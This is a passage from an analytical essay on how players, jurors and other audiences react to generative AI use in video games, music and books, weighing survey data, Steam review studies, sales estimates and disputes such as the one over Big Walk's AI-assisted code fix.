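Quantic Foundry thinks attitudes have worsened sharply. In its 2024 survey, 46 percent of respondents were negative about AI-generated quests and dialogue. In late 2025, asked about each separately, 77 percent were negative about quests and 83 percent about dialogue. A jump this large is unlikely to be chance, but the 2024 survey listed the item among many ordinary game features, while the later one placed the items among questions about AI, which may have reminded people of the controversy.

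Annual surveys of people who make games show the same trend with a more consistent method. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (Madanamootoo and Alla, 2026) cites three of these surveys by the Game Developers Conference. The share who thought generative AI was bad for the industry rose from 18 percent to 30 percent and then to 52 percent in 2026, while the share who thought it was good fell from 21 percent to 7 percent. People who make games could lose their jobs to AI, so their views may have changed for reasons that do not apply to players.

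Players' buying changed much less. fragwyz compared games released in the same month and found that AI games reached 100 reviews about 55 percent as often as other games. That ratio had not improved in two years. If players had become almost twice as hostile, AI games should have fallen further behind, unless better tools or more capable developers made up for the added hostility.

None of these trends supports the prediction that opposition will fade as AI becomes common. But photography took decades to win acceptance, and Steam's rule is less than three years old.

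### What reviewers recommend

Steam reviewers have to say whether they recommend a game, so their verdicts are easy to count. Bazzaz and Cooper collected 508,192 English-language reviews of games released between 2010 and 2025. About a third of the reviews covered games with an AI notice, and the rest covered games players had tagged as using procedural generation.

| Reviews included | Recommended procedural games | Recommended AI games | Gap in points |
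|---|---|---|---|
| All | 86.3% | 68.4% | 17.9 |
| Paid games | 86.9% | 78.9% | 8.0 |
| Free games | 83.1% | 50.1% | 33.0 |
| Unfinished games on early sale | 85.8% | 77.8% | 8.0 |
| Full releases | 86.8% | 65.7% | 21.1 |
| After at least two hours of play | 91.0% | 79.5% | 11.5 |

The 17.9-point gap is between different games, so it does not measure the effect of a label alone. The paid AI games cost $10.23 on average and the paid procedural games $14.70, which suggests that the AI games had smaller budgets. Players also often tag a game as procedurally generated to recommend it, which favours the procedural games in this comparison. The gap between AI games and games that use neither would probably be smaller.

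After Bazzaz and Cooper controlled for price, early sale and time played, reviewers were still less likely to recommend the AI games, with an odds ratio of 0.63. If 87 percent of reviewers recommended a game made without AI, that ratio would mean about 81 percent recommended an AI game matched on those three factors. Bazzaz and Cooper did not control for the games' quality, which may still explain most of the six-point gap.

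The result for free games is puzzling, because players who paid nothing have less reason to feel cheated. People who dislike AI may read the notice before spending $10 but download a free game without looking. Or a few unpopular free games may have attracted very many reviews. There is some reason to suspect this, since in the paper's separate breakdown by genre, AI games do slightly better than procedural ones in the "free-to-play" category.

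The gap narrows among people who played for at least two hours, the point after which Valve does not normally give refunds. This would make sense if AI put people off mainly by making them fear a bad game. But players who hate a game for any reason also stop early, so those who played for two hours were already more likely to recommend it.

Only 4.7 percent of reviews of AI games (7,834) mention AI, and 49.5 percent of these recommend the game. Without them, the recommendation rate for AI games rises from 68.4 to about 69.3 percent, so complaints that mention AI account for less than one point of the 17.9-point gap. Other reviewers may have disliked AI pictures without knowing what they were, or called them "soulless" without mentioning AI. Still, if open opposition to AI were the main reason for these games' poor reviews, far more reviewers should have mentioned it.

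These figures may not include the strongest opponents, because they read the notice and bought something else. Reviews are a better measure of buyers' satisfaction than of how many people refused to buy.

Games with a notice do not always get poor reviews. Madanamootoo and Alla found that the median AI game in their sample had 85.9 percent positive reviews, a normal figure for Steam. But they found data for only 86 of the 200 AI games they had drawn, and the original list favoured games with plenty of reviews, so the result is weak evidence about AI games that few people bought. Madanamootoo also co-founded a company that sells AI planning tools to game developers.

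In a smaller study, *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026) examined whether games with AI notices get more complaints about AI. They searched negative reviews for words linked to the dispute, such as "ChatGPT", "stolen" and "lazy". The rate was 22.3 percent for games with a notice and 17.2 percent for games without one. Games with a notice therefore had a rate about 5 points higher, but the margin of error ranged from 3 points lower to almost 13 points higher.

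The result is inconclusive. The final comparison covered 70 games with a notice and only 19 without, all with at least 30 negative reviews. The word list was also broad. Players call a developer lazy for many reasons, and they used "AI" for the behaviour of computer-controlled enemies long before image generators existed. This probably explains why so many complaints about games without a notice contained one of the words.

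### Enjoying a game and voting against it

The clearest objections to how the art was made come from players who praised a game and then refused to recommend it. In a review that Bazzaz and Cooper quote, one player wrote, "I LOVE THIS GAME, BUT I CANT MORALLY RECOMMEND IT." The player thought the game was close to perfect and said that the AI art, used for some of the scenery, did not affect play, but objected that buying the game would set a precedent.

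Another reviewer found a free game "reasonably fun" but gave it a thumbs down so that large publishers would not come to see AI art as normal. A third wrote, "If you can't pay artists you don't deserve my support." Some said they would change their review if the developer removed the AI material. Many said they would rather have worse art by a person than polished art by AI.

Most of these reviewers cited jobs or what their support would encourage, reasons Kysar would call instrumental. Some were also concerned that training material was stolen, but few mentioned the environment.

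It is harder to say how many reviews reject a good game on principle. The 600 reviews that Bazzaz and Cooper's coders sorted were 70 percent negative by design, and the coders were sometimes unsure whether "slop" was a complaint about principle or quality. The sample therefore cannot show which kind of complaint is more common. Even if all 7,834 reviews that mentioned AI had rejected a good game on principle, they would still be fewer than one in 20 reviews.

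### Game Oracle's sales estimate

The most widely reported sales figure comes from Ross Burton of Game Oracle, a company that analyses the games market. In *AI in Games*, Burton (2025) asked how many more or fewer reviews the same game would get if its developer used AI. He used reviews in place of sales because developers rarely publish sales, and he counted them up to one month after release because most games sell best at launch.

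The study's sample had 9,879 paid games released between January and October 2025, of which 17.9 percent had an AI notice. Games with the notice averaged 4 reviews in their first month, compared with 7 for the other games, according to Notebookcheck's *Study suggests AI is hurting video game sales*. Among games with at least 100 reviews, 84.6 percent of reviews were positive for games with the notice and 88.3 percent for the rest.

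A simple comparison could mislead, since beginners may be more likely both to use AI and to sell few copies. Burton therefore diagrammed the factors he thought might affect AI use and reviews to decide what to hold constant. PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam* reports that AI games had about 53 percent fewer reviews after he controlled for publisher, developer experience and type of game.

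Review counts are an imperfect measure of sales. According to Game Industry Library, games with fewer than 100 reviews sell about 36 copies per review, while mid-sized games sell about 53. Since AI games get fewer reviews, their sales may be further behind than the review counts suggest. But people who play a game for a long time are more likely to review it, and Bazzaz and Cooper found that reviewers of AI games had typically played for 2.4 hours, compared with 6.1 for procedural games. AI games may therefore sell more copies per review than Burton assumed.

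Burton also assumed that developers tell the truth about AI, because breaking Valve's rules would put their income at risk. If some successful studios hid their use of AI, his comparison group contains AI games that sold well, and the true difference between games made with and without AI is smaller than he found.

### What a difference in quality could explain

Burton had no direct measure of budget, marketing or polish. Suppose polished games get 100 reviews in their first month and rough ones get 10. If half of the games without AI are polished but only 18 percent of the AI games are, games without AI will average 55 reviews and AI games about 26. AI games would then have about 52 percent fewer reviews even if no player cared about AI.

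The example is extreme, because Burton's controls for publisher and experience should account for part of such a difference. But fragwyz estimates that the top 1 percent of games on Steam earn about 94 percent of the revenue, so even a modest difference in how many good games each group contains could have a large effect on the groups' averages.

Burton's report tries to answer this worry by calculating how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain the 53 percent penalty. In the passage that PC Gamer quotes, the cause would have to multiply the odds of AI use by 2.7 and reduce reviews by 22 percent. The 22 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the penalty. Even if every AI game had a trait that reduced reviews by 22 percent, and no other game had it, AI games would be only 22 percent behind. The figure makes more sense if it refers to one step on a scale of quality, because games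 three steps apart would then differ by about 53 percent (0.78 × 0.78 × 0.78 ≈ 0.47).

Even a perfect estimate would not isolate opposition to how a game was made. Burton set out to measure the whole effect of using AI, including any harm it does to the game. The penalty therefore includes both players who don't buy because the pictures in the trailer are ugly and players who read the notice and refuse on principle. To separate them, a researcher would need games whose AI material nobody could detect, and would have to show the notice to some shoppers and hide it from others. Valve could run that test, but there is no sign that it has.

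The drop in sales was largest for established studios, at 40 to 60 percent, according to Tech4Gamers' *AI Use In Games Leads To 40-60% Drop In Sales, Study Reveals*. AI made no difference for low-quality games. Players may be harder on studios that could have afforded artists, which would fit the objection about jobs. But a low-quality game that sells almost nothing has few sales to lose, so the same pattern could arise if players were equally hostile to AI in every game.

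The 53 percent figure is too uncertain to use as an estimate of a notice's effect, but it should not be dismissed. fragwyz used a different method and more games, and got a similar result for the share reaching 100 reviews. AI games do sell worse on average, but how much of that comes from players' objections is unknown.

### Games that sold well anyway

GamesRadar+'s *Steam games that openly use generative AI earned $660 million this year* reports that 12 games with AI notices earned at least $10 million each. They included the space strategy game *Stellaris*, the life simulator *inZOI* and a *Call of Duty* game.

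These successes show that players will buy games with AI material. They are still consistent with Burton, because a game that sold two million copies might have sold three million if it had carried no notice. Such successes are also rare. fragwyz found that the two best-selling AI games in a quarter often earned 45 to 79 percent of all AI game revenue. From late 2025 onwards, AI games made up 10 to 27 percent of sales and about a third of new releases.

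*The Finals*, a team shooter, is a common example of a game that used AI extensively and remained hugely popular. It is free to download, though, and Burton left free games out of his sample. Its success shows that many people will play a game with AI material, but downloading a free game is a smaller commitment than buying one for $60.

To see what successful AI games have in common, fragwyz compared the notices of 138 games that had at least 1,000 reviews with those of 400 that had fewer than 50. AI art appeared in 57 percent of the successful games' notices and 72 percent of the others'. The successful games' notices were three times as likely to mention AI voices or translation. They were also longer and more often said that a person had checked the results.

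Budgets and marketing may explain results that developers could take as evidence that players forgive AI voices more readily than AI pictures, or that a reassuring notice helps sales. A studio has little reason to generate voices unless its game has a lot of dialogue, and it has more reason to translate a game if it expects customers abroad. Such games usually have larger budgets. A carefully worded notice may come from a studio with a marketing department, whose other work probably does more for sales than the notice does.

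PC Gamer notes that *Crimson Desert*, a fantasy adventure game released in 2026, sold millions of copies after its developer used AI for placeholders, which are temporary pictures that artists are supposed to replace before release. *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* also used AI placeholders during development and won several awards. Their success is weak evidence that players will accept AI art in a finished game, because the developers didn't intend players to see the placeholders.

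## When AI use leaves no trace in the finished game

If artists replace every AI placeholder before a game comes out, players see no AI art in the finished game. Those who still object are unlikely to be complaining about quality, and those who have finished the game already know how good it is. Such cases are the clearest test outside a laboratory of whether people object to how art was made, because the people reacting are real buyers and judges. But players often learn about the AI use long after release, and they may then be angry that nobody told them, whatever they think of AI itself.

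The best-documented case is *Big Walk*, a game in which friends explore and solve puzzles together. House House, the Australian studio behind *Untitled Goose Game*, released it in August 2026 to excellent reviews. Three months later, it became the centre of a dispute over a few lines of code.

### The jurors' pledge

The Independent Games Festival (IGF) gives annual prizes to games by independent developers. For the 2027 awards, it required entrants to declare any use of AI at all. One of its judges reports in Possibility Space's *In Defence Of Giving A Shit* (2026) that a huge number of games declared AI use, including some by prominent developers who had not told the public. Most discussion threads among the judges have four or five comments, but the one about *Big Walk* grew to about 150.

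On 9 November 2026, 19 Independent Games Festival jurors announced that they would not vote for any game that used generative AI in any capacity. Plunkett (2026) reproduces their statement in *Some IGF Judges Are 'Declining To Vote For Any Game That Uses*. They listed harms to the environment, to the incomes and bargaining power of creative workers, to the minds of users and to the supply of reliable information. They argued that these harms are the same whether AI produces music, art or code, and that AI developers had also used programmers' past work as training data without consent. Kerr (2026), in *We feel responsible to push past defeatism*, reports that they wanted the festival to adopt an anti-AI policy.

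None of these reasons concerns quality, and the jurors began by calling the year's entries incredible. In *It might be impossible to develop a game without some amount of*, Wen (2026) reports that Osama Dorias, who signed the statement, compares AI use to other grounds on which a juror might rule out a game, such as a huge team, problematic leadership or questionable funding. The comparison is helpful because players cannot see a game's funding on the screen either.

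The 19 jurors who signed the statement spoke only for themselves. The festival's leaders let them publish it, but had told all jurors to vote according to their own tastes and values. Many jurors had serious reservations about the statement, and some others feared that signing it would damage their careers. The judge who writes for Possibility Space estimates that a third of the judging pool would refuse to consider a game made with AI.

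Even a few jurors could decide a prize by refusing to consider a game. *A chatbot helped fix ten lines of an indie game* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that roughly seven to ten jurors pick each category's finalists. If a game needs five votes from a panel of nine and three jurors refuse to consider it, it needs five of the other six. But a pledge by some jurors is not a ban, and Popular AI had found no ruling against *Big Walk* by 28 November.

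### A ten-line fix

The jurors did not name *Big Walk*, but people on social media did within hours. On 10 November House House confirmed that it had used large language models, the programs behind chatbots, late in development. *Big Walk Used AI In 'The Final Stretch' Of Development* (Plunkett, 2026) reports the studio's estimate that "well under 0.1%" of the game's code had anything to do with them. The studio said it had not used generative AI for anything else.

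For example, House House said the game ran 50 percent slower for about 20 seconds at sunrise and sunset because it was drawing shadows cast by distant objects behind the player. The developers studied the responsible code in the game engine Unity, then asked one of Unity's engineers, who concluded that what they wanted was impossible. A chatbot eventually suggested a possible fix, which worked after the developers rewrote it extensively. The fix was about ten lines long.

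All a player could notice about this fix is that the game no longer slows down. Anyone who opposes AI because it makes games worse should welcome the fix. Popular AI points out that House House published neither the code nor a line count for its other uses of chatbots, so outsiders cannot check the studio's estimate. Still, players had been praising the game for three months without anyone detecting AI in it.

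The fix is also a hard case for people who object because they want art to come from a person, since few players see a shadow calculation as its programmer's self-expression. The jurors replied that programming is a creative discipline. That is true of the code that controls how a character jumps, but the argument is less convincing for a workaround that makes distant shadows disappear.

Other arguments apply better when AI use leaves no trace in the finished game. If it is wrong to train AI on people's work without permission, it is wrong for code as well as pictures, although House House benefited very little from that work. The strongest objection to such a small use is that it helps normalise AI. House House shared this worry. It feared that disclosures like its own might make AI seem inevitable, and it apologised to people trying to limit the technology's harm.

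A juror who refuses to vote for a game because of ten lines of AI-generated code may still think that a thousand generated pictures are far worse. The juror may want a rule without exceptions because it is easier to explain and avoids arguments over whether 0.1 percent is acceptable and 1 percent is not. So the refusal doesn't necessarily mean that the juror has the attitude psychologists test for when they ask whether a little of a practice is as wrong as a lot.

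### Reviews and refunds

Negative reviews appeared on Steam the same day. *『Big Walk』デバッグへのAI使用公表でSteamに低評価相次ぐ。一方、批判は行き過ぎとの声* (失野, 2026) gives the counts for the first two days. Vaporlens' *Big Walk Review Summary* (2026) gives comparison figures from the day after the game's release.

| Reviews | Positive | Negative | Share negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 August | 964 | 156 | 14% |
| 10 November | 426 | 366 | 46% |
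| 11 November | 652 | 130 | 17% |

The share of negative reviews more than tripled on the day of the disclosure and was almost back to its launch level a day later. The launch figures are an imperfect baseline, because early reviewers complained about crashes and voice chat problems that the studio may have fixed since. In November, some people wrote positive reviews to say that the criticism had gone too far, so the recovery doesn't show that the critics had changed their minds.

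GamesRadar+'s *Big Walk devs admit to gen AI use* reports that there were refunds as well. Valve does not publish refund figures, so their number is unknown. It usually limits refunds to games bought within the past two weeks and played for less than two hours, which would exclude most people who had enjoyed *Big Walk* since August. Refund requests are also common for reasons unrelated to AI. In August, before players knew about the chatbot, Vaporlens counted 117 reviews suggesting a refund.

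### The studio's defenders

Cliff Bleszinski, lead designer of the original *Gears of War* games, said the people attacking *Big Walk* needed to get over themselves. He thinks that many if not all developers now use AI and that reactions like this one stop them from admitting it, according to GamesRadar+'s *Ex-Gears of War lead says Big Walk AI critics "need to get..."*.

John Walker, a writer for the games site Kotaku, was a more reluctant defender. He hates the use of AI in coding and wants developers to stop. But he suspects that almost all the year's best games used it and that *Big Walk* used it least, so he called the reaction a "public flogging" that would demoralise a great studio and achieve little else. His colleague Carolyn Petit replied that a practice everyone has adopted is exactly the kind people need to refuse clearly. *A Big Talk About Big Walk's AI Fallout* (Parrish, 2026)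 records their exchange.

Petit is right to reply that a practice does not become acceptable by becoming common, but Walker's point about fairness still holds. If dozens of studios did the same thing, punishing the one whose admission became public teaches the others to keep quiet. Dorias, who stands by his refusal to vote for games made with AI, agrees that House House did not deserve to be the scapegoat, since other studios had also declared AI use to the festival but not on Steam.

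The judge at Possibility Space rejects the word "flogging" and thinks creative communities should argue about what they will accept. But the judge thinks it is unfair to charge developers an entry fee without telling them that a third of the judges will not consider their game. According to Wen, Robin Ward, a developer at Evil Trout, thinks House House would probably have been less likely to use a chatbot if it had known it would lose the award for doing so.

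### Anger at the use and anger at the silence

Some of the players who gave *Big Walk* a negative review were mainly upset that nobody had told them about the AI. 失野 describes one who thought the game was good but wanted to know about the AI before buying, to decide whether to support a company that uses it. Another had enjoyed playing with friends but no longer trusted the studio. Ash Parrish thought many people would have accepted the same disclosure if it had come at release, and said losing the choice felt much worse than the use of AI.

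Petit objected to the use of AI itself, so earlier disclosure would not have satisfied her. She called AI "stolen labor no matter how you cut it" and thought the game should not receive honours at the festival.

The two complaints are partly linked. Players resent a studio's silence about AI, but not about its brand of keyboard, because they, or people they respect, think the use of AI matters. Someone with no objection to AI can still be angry if a studio hides it from people who do object. House House had also taken progressive public stands and was known for careful work by hand, so some fans felt that it had let them down in a way that a large publisher could not have.

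It is also debatable whether House House concealed anything. It disclosed its AI use to the festival, which asked, but not to Steam's customers, because Valve's form does not cover chatbots or code. Players who felt misled were therefore partly objecting to Valve's rule.

Three earlier disputes help separate anger at AI use from anger at hiding it, because the AI use became known in a different way in each.

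| Game | What AI did | Players could see or hear it | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Big Walk* | Helped with code | No | The studio told the festival, and others made it public |
| *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* | Made temporary textures | Only until an early update | Players spotted them |
| *Divinity* | Helped with early ideas | The game was not finished | The head of the studio told a reporter |
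| *Tomb Raider IV–VI Remastered* | Altered an actor's voice | Yes | Players and the actor noticed |

### *Clair Obscur* and its prizes

*Clair Obscur*, a fantasy role-playing game by the French studio Sandfall Interactive, came out in April 2025 with a few AI-generated textures, the images that cover surfaces in a game. Sandfall said they were placeholders left in by mistake, and replaced them within days. In December the Indie Game Awards named *Clair Obscur* Game of the Year and best debut, then withdrew both prizes. The textures had been gone for months by then, so the organisers were not judging anything a new player would see.

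They said that their rules barred generative AI and that Sandfall had told them when it entered that it had used none. Either reason would have been enough, so we can't tell from the decision whether they minded the textures or the false statement more. The Game Awards, a larger ceremony without such a rule, had also made *Clair Obscur* Game of the Year that month and did not withdraw its prizes. This suggests that the outcome depended more on each award's entry requirements than on any general revulsion at the game.

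The withdrawn Game of the Year prize went to *Blue Prince*, whose publisher soon had to deny The Escapist's accusation of AI use. Judges cannot detect invisible AI use by playing a game, so an award that bans it can rely only on what studios declare. Studios that have not used AI also have difficulty proving it. When people demanded proof that *Shrine's Legacy* was made without AI, its developer posted pictures of the game's code, according to VICE's *Steam Reviews Have a Serious AI Problem That Needs to Be Fixed*, but such pictures do not show who wrote the code.

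### Larian and *Tomb Raider*

Larian Studios, which made *Baldur's Gate 3*, is the clearest example of a studio that angered people just by using AI. In December 2025 its head, Swen Vincke, told Bloomberg that staff were using generative AI to explore ideas, prepare presentations, develop early concept art and write placeholder text for the next *Divinity* game. Many fans and artists were furious, even though he said the finished game would contain nothing made by AI.

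Vincke had volunteered the information years before anyone could buy the game, so nobody could accuse him of hiding it from customers, and there was no finished game to dislike. He answered the worry about jobs by saying that Larian employed 23 concept artists and was hiring more. Some artists objected that searching for references and trying out ideas is itself part of making art, which is close to the view that a person should make the creative decisions. Others could still object to how the tools were trained.

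In January 2026 Larian said it would stop using generative AI while developing concept art, so that nobody could doubt where the art came from. The protest therefore changed a studio's practice, even though players would not see the difference. This is some evidence that protesting is worthwhile for its effects, though Larian gave up only one use of AI and lost little by announcing it.

In the *Tomb Raider* case, by contrast, the AI left an audible trace. In 2025 players of the remastered *Tomb Raider IV–VI* noticed that some French lines sounded wrong. Françoise Cadol, who had voiced Lara Croft in French since the 1990s, had not agreed to any use of AI. The publisher, Aspyr, removed the altered lines and said it had not known that an outside partner had used AI.

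In this case, the lines sounded bad, a known performer had not given permission, and even the publisher said it had not been told. The anger is easy to understand, but with all three complaints present, it is hard to tell which mattered most. With *Big Walk*, by contrast, no programmer could identify a particular line of code as their own, yet people still objected.

### The cost of telling and of being caught

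House House might have avoided the dispute by saying nothing to the festival. Schilke and Reimann's thirteen experiments help explain why studios are tempted to stay silent. People who admitted using AI lost trust, although those who were exposed lost more. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and gentler wording did not prevent the loss. Schilke and Reimann attribute it mainly to legitimacy, meaning that participants thought AI users had departed from the proper way to do the work.

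Admitting AI use is the safer policy only if exposure is likely enough, though people often assume it is safer simply because exposure does more damage. Suppose a studio would lose 1,000 sales by admitting AI use and 1,500 if it were exposed. If it stays quiet and has a 20 percent chance of exposure, it loses 300 sales on average, far fewer than by admitting it. Admitting it loses fewer sales only when the chance of exposure is above two in three. A ten-line code fix doesn't carry that much risk, though an image with a six-fingered hand may well do so.

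A rule can change this calculation even if nobody can enforce it reliably. The judge at Possibility Space concedes that a studio could easily sneak AI past a ban, but argues that a ban makes being found out much more damaging. If a studio would lose 10,000 sales when exposed because it had broken an explicit promise, honesty would lose it fewer sales on average whenever the chance of exposure was above one in ten. Sandfall's lost prizes fit this argument, since its earlier statement to the organisers made the later admission do much more harm.

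Schilke and Reimann's participants were mostly judging strangers at work, not a studio whose games they loved. Fans may forgive more because they already trust the studio, or less because they feel betrayed. The experiments also measured trust in people, and a player can distrust House House while still thinking *Big Walk* is wonderful. 失野 describes a reviewer who took almost that position, criticising the gap between the studio's principles and its conduct but recommending the game.

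### What Steam asks developers to disclose

Valve's original disclosure form asked developers about generative AI in general terms. In January 2026, ten months before the dispute, Valve revised the form to specify that developers must disclose AI material made in advance if it appears in marketing or "ships with your game, and is consumed by players". Valve added that efficiency gains from AI tools were not the focus of the question, according to PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form*.

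There is a strong practical case for this line. Much of the software that professionals use now has AI features, so if even using a spreadsheet required a notice, almost every game would soon carry one and buyers would learn nothing from it. Popular AI notes that the form has no blanket exemption for generated code, but Valve seems to have meant to leave out uses like House House's debugging.

Valve's disclosure rule suits people who object to the quality of AI art much better than people who object to how it was made. It separates AI that players encounter from AI that they don't, much like the distinction between product and process that Kysar criticised. A buyer who fears ugly pictures gets a warning, but a buyer who thinks all AI relies on stolen work wouldn't learn that a game's designers had sketched every monster with a generator before artists redrew it.

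Carless's survey found both tolerance of AI in programming and a wish to be told about it. Both reactions also appeared in the *Big Walk* reviews. They are consistent, since a player might be willing to buy a game with AI-assisted code and still want to be told about it so they can decide for themselves.

### Where developers would draw the line

Developers who support Steam's AI notices tend to emphasize players' choice. *Steam's required AI disclosure is the right move*, a July 2026 GamesRadar+ report by Austin Wood, draws on interviews with nearly three dozen developers. The creator of *Erenshor*, known as Burgee, said players have a right to know how their games are made and to choose what they support. Brandon Sheffield, director of *Demonschool*, wanted every platform to require a notice, although he thinks many developers don't comply. Wood quoted developers who raised the subject,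 so the interviews cannot show how common these views are.

Developers agree less about code than about art. The game workers' branch of the British union IWGB and other European unions published a manifesto against generative AI at any stage of development, including early concept art and reference material. The unions claim that work with AI is less fulfilling and educational than the same work without it. Wen quotes an unnamed developer who found the opposite. They used to spend 80 percent of the time working out how to build a feature, and can now build one in an afternoon and think about why the game needs it.

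That developer's account is a fair answer to the claim that AI always makes work less rewarding. It does not address the complaint about training, and it may not reassure the engineers whom the developer once had to persuade and wait for, because people like them may lose a place on a team when a developer can work alone.

A ban on all AI use is also hard to define. Ward co-developed the new version of *The Roottrees are Dead*, a detective game whose original edition used pictures from Midjourney. A human artist replaced the pictures for the Steam release but used the originals as a reference. Ward says the game would still count as an AI game under a strict rule. Demonxz95, in *House House Responds to Its AI Controversy Regarding Big Walk*, asks about a developer who requests plot ideas from a chatbot and uses none of them. Popular AI raises the case of a developer who reads an AI-assisted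 answer on a forum and then works out the solution independently.

These questions do not refute the objection, since people can recognise clear cases of a wrong without agreeing on borderline ones. But they show that "no AI" can mean different promises. A studio might promise that the game contains no AI material, that its staff never used a generator, or that nothing they used involved AI. Players can check only the first of these, and only sometimes.

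### How many people make a backlash

The disputes over *Big Walk* and *Divinity* show that some people object to how a game is made even when the finished work gives them no reason to. The *Big Walk* reviewers who praised the game but rejected the studio's conduct are especially good evidence, because they had played it. Poor quality, or guesses about quality, therefore cannot explain all the hostility.

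The reviews of *Big Walk* give only a rough idea of how common such people are. If 14 percent of reviews had been negative, as was normal for the game, its 1,078 positive reviews on 10 and 11 November would have come with about 174 negative ones. There were 496, so the disclosure probably added at least 320. Vaporlens estimated that the game had sold about 75,000 copies by the day after its release, so even if all 496 negative reviews were protests, they came from less than 1 percent of buyers.

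This is a lower limit on the number of people who minded. Most buyers never write reviews, and many had probably stopped playing by November or had not heard the news. The game's owners may also include some of the Steam users who told Carless that they would not consider a game with any AI notice. But not writing a review isn't evidence that an owner was angry, and a few hundred reviews in one day are enough to produce headlines about a backlash.

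Later events leave it unclear how much damage the disclosure did. About a week later, *Big Walk* received four Game Awards nominations, including Best Independent Game (Dean, 2026, *The 2026 Game Awards Nominees Are*), but the judges may have voted before they knew about the chatbot. The 53 percent shortfall in reviews that PC Gamer reported can't be used to estimate lost sales here, because it concerns games that carried an AI notice. Meanwhile, *Slotbound*, which a solo developer made with generative AI tools, earned over $1 million in its first week on Steam, according to Wen.

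The well-known cases are also a skewed sample of invisible AI use. House House and Larian are admired studios with devoted fans, and *Clair Obscur* was one of the most praised games of its year. People expect more of such studios, and reporters are more likely to cover their mistakes. Many other developers declared AI use to the festival, but their names never became public, so nobody knows how their players would have reacted.

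## How the objection appears in music, books, film and comics

Unlike Steam's customers, listeners, readers and cinemagoers rarely see a notice about AI before they pay. They often learn of its use from the news, after they have enjoyed the work. Music sites, publishers and prize juries therefore largely decide for them whether to accept such work. In books and comics, publishers and juries have often been strict, even about work that audiences liked.

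### Songs that pass as human

Few people can pick out an AI-generated song by ear. In October 2025 the polling firm Ipsos asked 9,000 adults in eight countries to listen to three rock clips and decide whether AI had made them. Ninety-seven percent failed, according to Deezer (2025), the French streaming service that paid for the survey. AI had made two of the clips, and the third came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025).

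Deezer did not define failure. If it meant getting at least one of the three clips wrong, people who tossed a coin for each clip would have failed only 87.5 percent of the time, so the participants did worse than chance. They probably assumed that a song was human unless it sounded odd. Someone who labeled one clip in five as AI, at random, would get all three right about 3 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 0.03). The result is good evidence that the two AI songs in the test passed as human, but weaker evidence about AI music in general.

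The same people worried more about musicians than about quality. Seventy-three percent thought it unethical for AI companies to use copyrighted music without the artist's clear approval, and 70 percent thought AI music threatened musicians' livelihoods, while 51 percent expected it to bring more generic, low-quality songs. But people can agree with such statements without giving anything up, and Deezer has an interest in the answers because it promotes its own software for detecting AI music.

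It is less clear what listeners would do. Forty percent of streaming users said they would skip AI music without listening to it, but 66 percent said they would listen at least once out of curiosity, so at least 6 percent must have said both.

AI songs get few plays on Deezer, but this may not be because people avoid them. They made up 34 percent of daily uploads but only about 0.5 percent of streams. Up to 70 percent of those streams were fraudulent, so genuine streams of AI songs may have been as little as 0.15 percent of the total. Deezer leaves AI songs out of its recommendations and playlists, so most users would never come across one. New songs by unknown musicians also get few plays, whether or not they were made with AI.

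The Velvet Sundown is the best-known act whose listeners found out that its music was AI-generated. According to The Jerusalem Post, it had around one million monthly listeners on Spotify before the discovery. Relix's *Bandcamp Bans AI-Generated Music* (2026) mentions more than 500,000. Relix does not date its figure, which may come from before the discovery, so the difference is not evidence that listeners left. Spotify also counts anyone who has played a single song in the past 28 days, so people curious about the hoax would raise the total even if every earlier fan had left.

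Spotify could answer the question better by measuring what share of the people who had saved the band's songs before the news broke later deleted them, and comparing that with the usual rate for a new band. It has not published such figures.

Relix also mentions Breaking Rust, an AI act that topped Billboard's chart for country downloads. People paid for this music, which is stronger evidence than streaming it. But so few people still buy downloads that a song can top the chart with a small number of sales, and some buyers may not have known that AI was involved.

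### Bandcamp's ban

Bandcamp, a site where fans buy music from artists, banned AI music on 13 January 2026. Its policy forbids music "generated wholly or in substantial part by AI" and any use of AI to impersonate other artists or styles. Bandcamp wants fans to be confident that humans created the music they find there, according to the announcement reproduced in The Needle Drop's *Bandcamp bans AI music from the platform*. The announcement gives no standard of quality, so the ban applies to AI music however good it is.

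Ars Technica's *Bandcamp bans purely AI-generated music from its platform* (2026) notes that many musicians use AI for smaller jobs, such as cleaning up a recording or suggesting chords. The words "in substantial part" in Bandcamp's rule seem to allow this, but Bandcamp decides how much is substantial. Bandcamp also says it may remove music on suspicion alone, according to Side-Line's *Bandcamp bans AI music uploads with new generative AI policy*. That makes the rule easier to enforce but exposes human musicians to the kind of false accusation that digital illustrators already face.

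Bandcamp also has a commercial reason for the ban. Its general manager, Dan Melnick, calls it an "artist first platform", according to CMS's *AI-Generated Music* (2026). Many of its customers buy albums they could stream elsewhere because they want to support a musician. They would feel cheated if there were no musician to support, even if they loved the album.

Deezer keeps AI songs on its service but tags them and does not recommend them, so listeners who object can skip them and others can still search for them. In its survey, 80 percent of respondents wanted labels on fully AI-generated music, while 45 percent of streaming users wanted to filter it out. As in Carless's survey of Steam users, more people wanted to be told about AI than wanted to avoid it.

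### Promises from authors

The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for its members' books in January 2025. The Guild said in its announcement that AI-generated books were flooding online shops and that some "even read like" books by people. The mark is therefore meant for readers who care whether a person wrote a book but can't tell from the text. In March 2026 the Guild opened the scheme to all authors with books published in the United States, according to a later announcement.

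The Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* says that a certified book may contain only a minimal amount of AI-generated text. Authors may use an AI spell checker, but not a program that rewrites whole sentences. They may ask a chatbot for only very general ideas, and letting it develop the plot or characters goes against the spirit of the scheme even if none of its text appears in the book. They may not put the certification mark on an AI-generated cover.

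The Guild does not read the books, because it knows of no reliable test for AI text. Authors verify their identity and sign a legal agreement, and non-members pay $10 per title. The Guild denies that this is just an honour system, arguing that publishers also rely on an author's signed promise that a book is original. The comparison is fair, but the threat of a lawsuit deters only people who think they might be caught, so the mark is better evidence that an author accepted a legal risk than that the book contains no AI text.

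Science fiction writers took a harder line over the Nebula Awards, which members of the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association (SFWA) vote on. The rules that SFWA (2025) published on 19 December barred books written wholly by large language models. An author who had used one for part of a book would have had to disclose it, and the ballot would have shown voters how it was used. Gizmodo describes this approach as trusting the voters.

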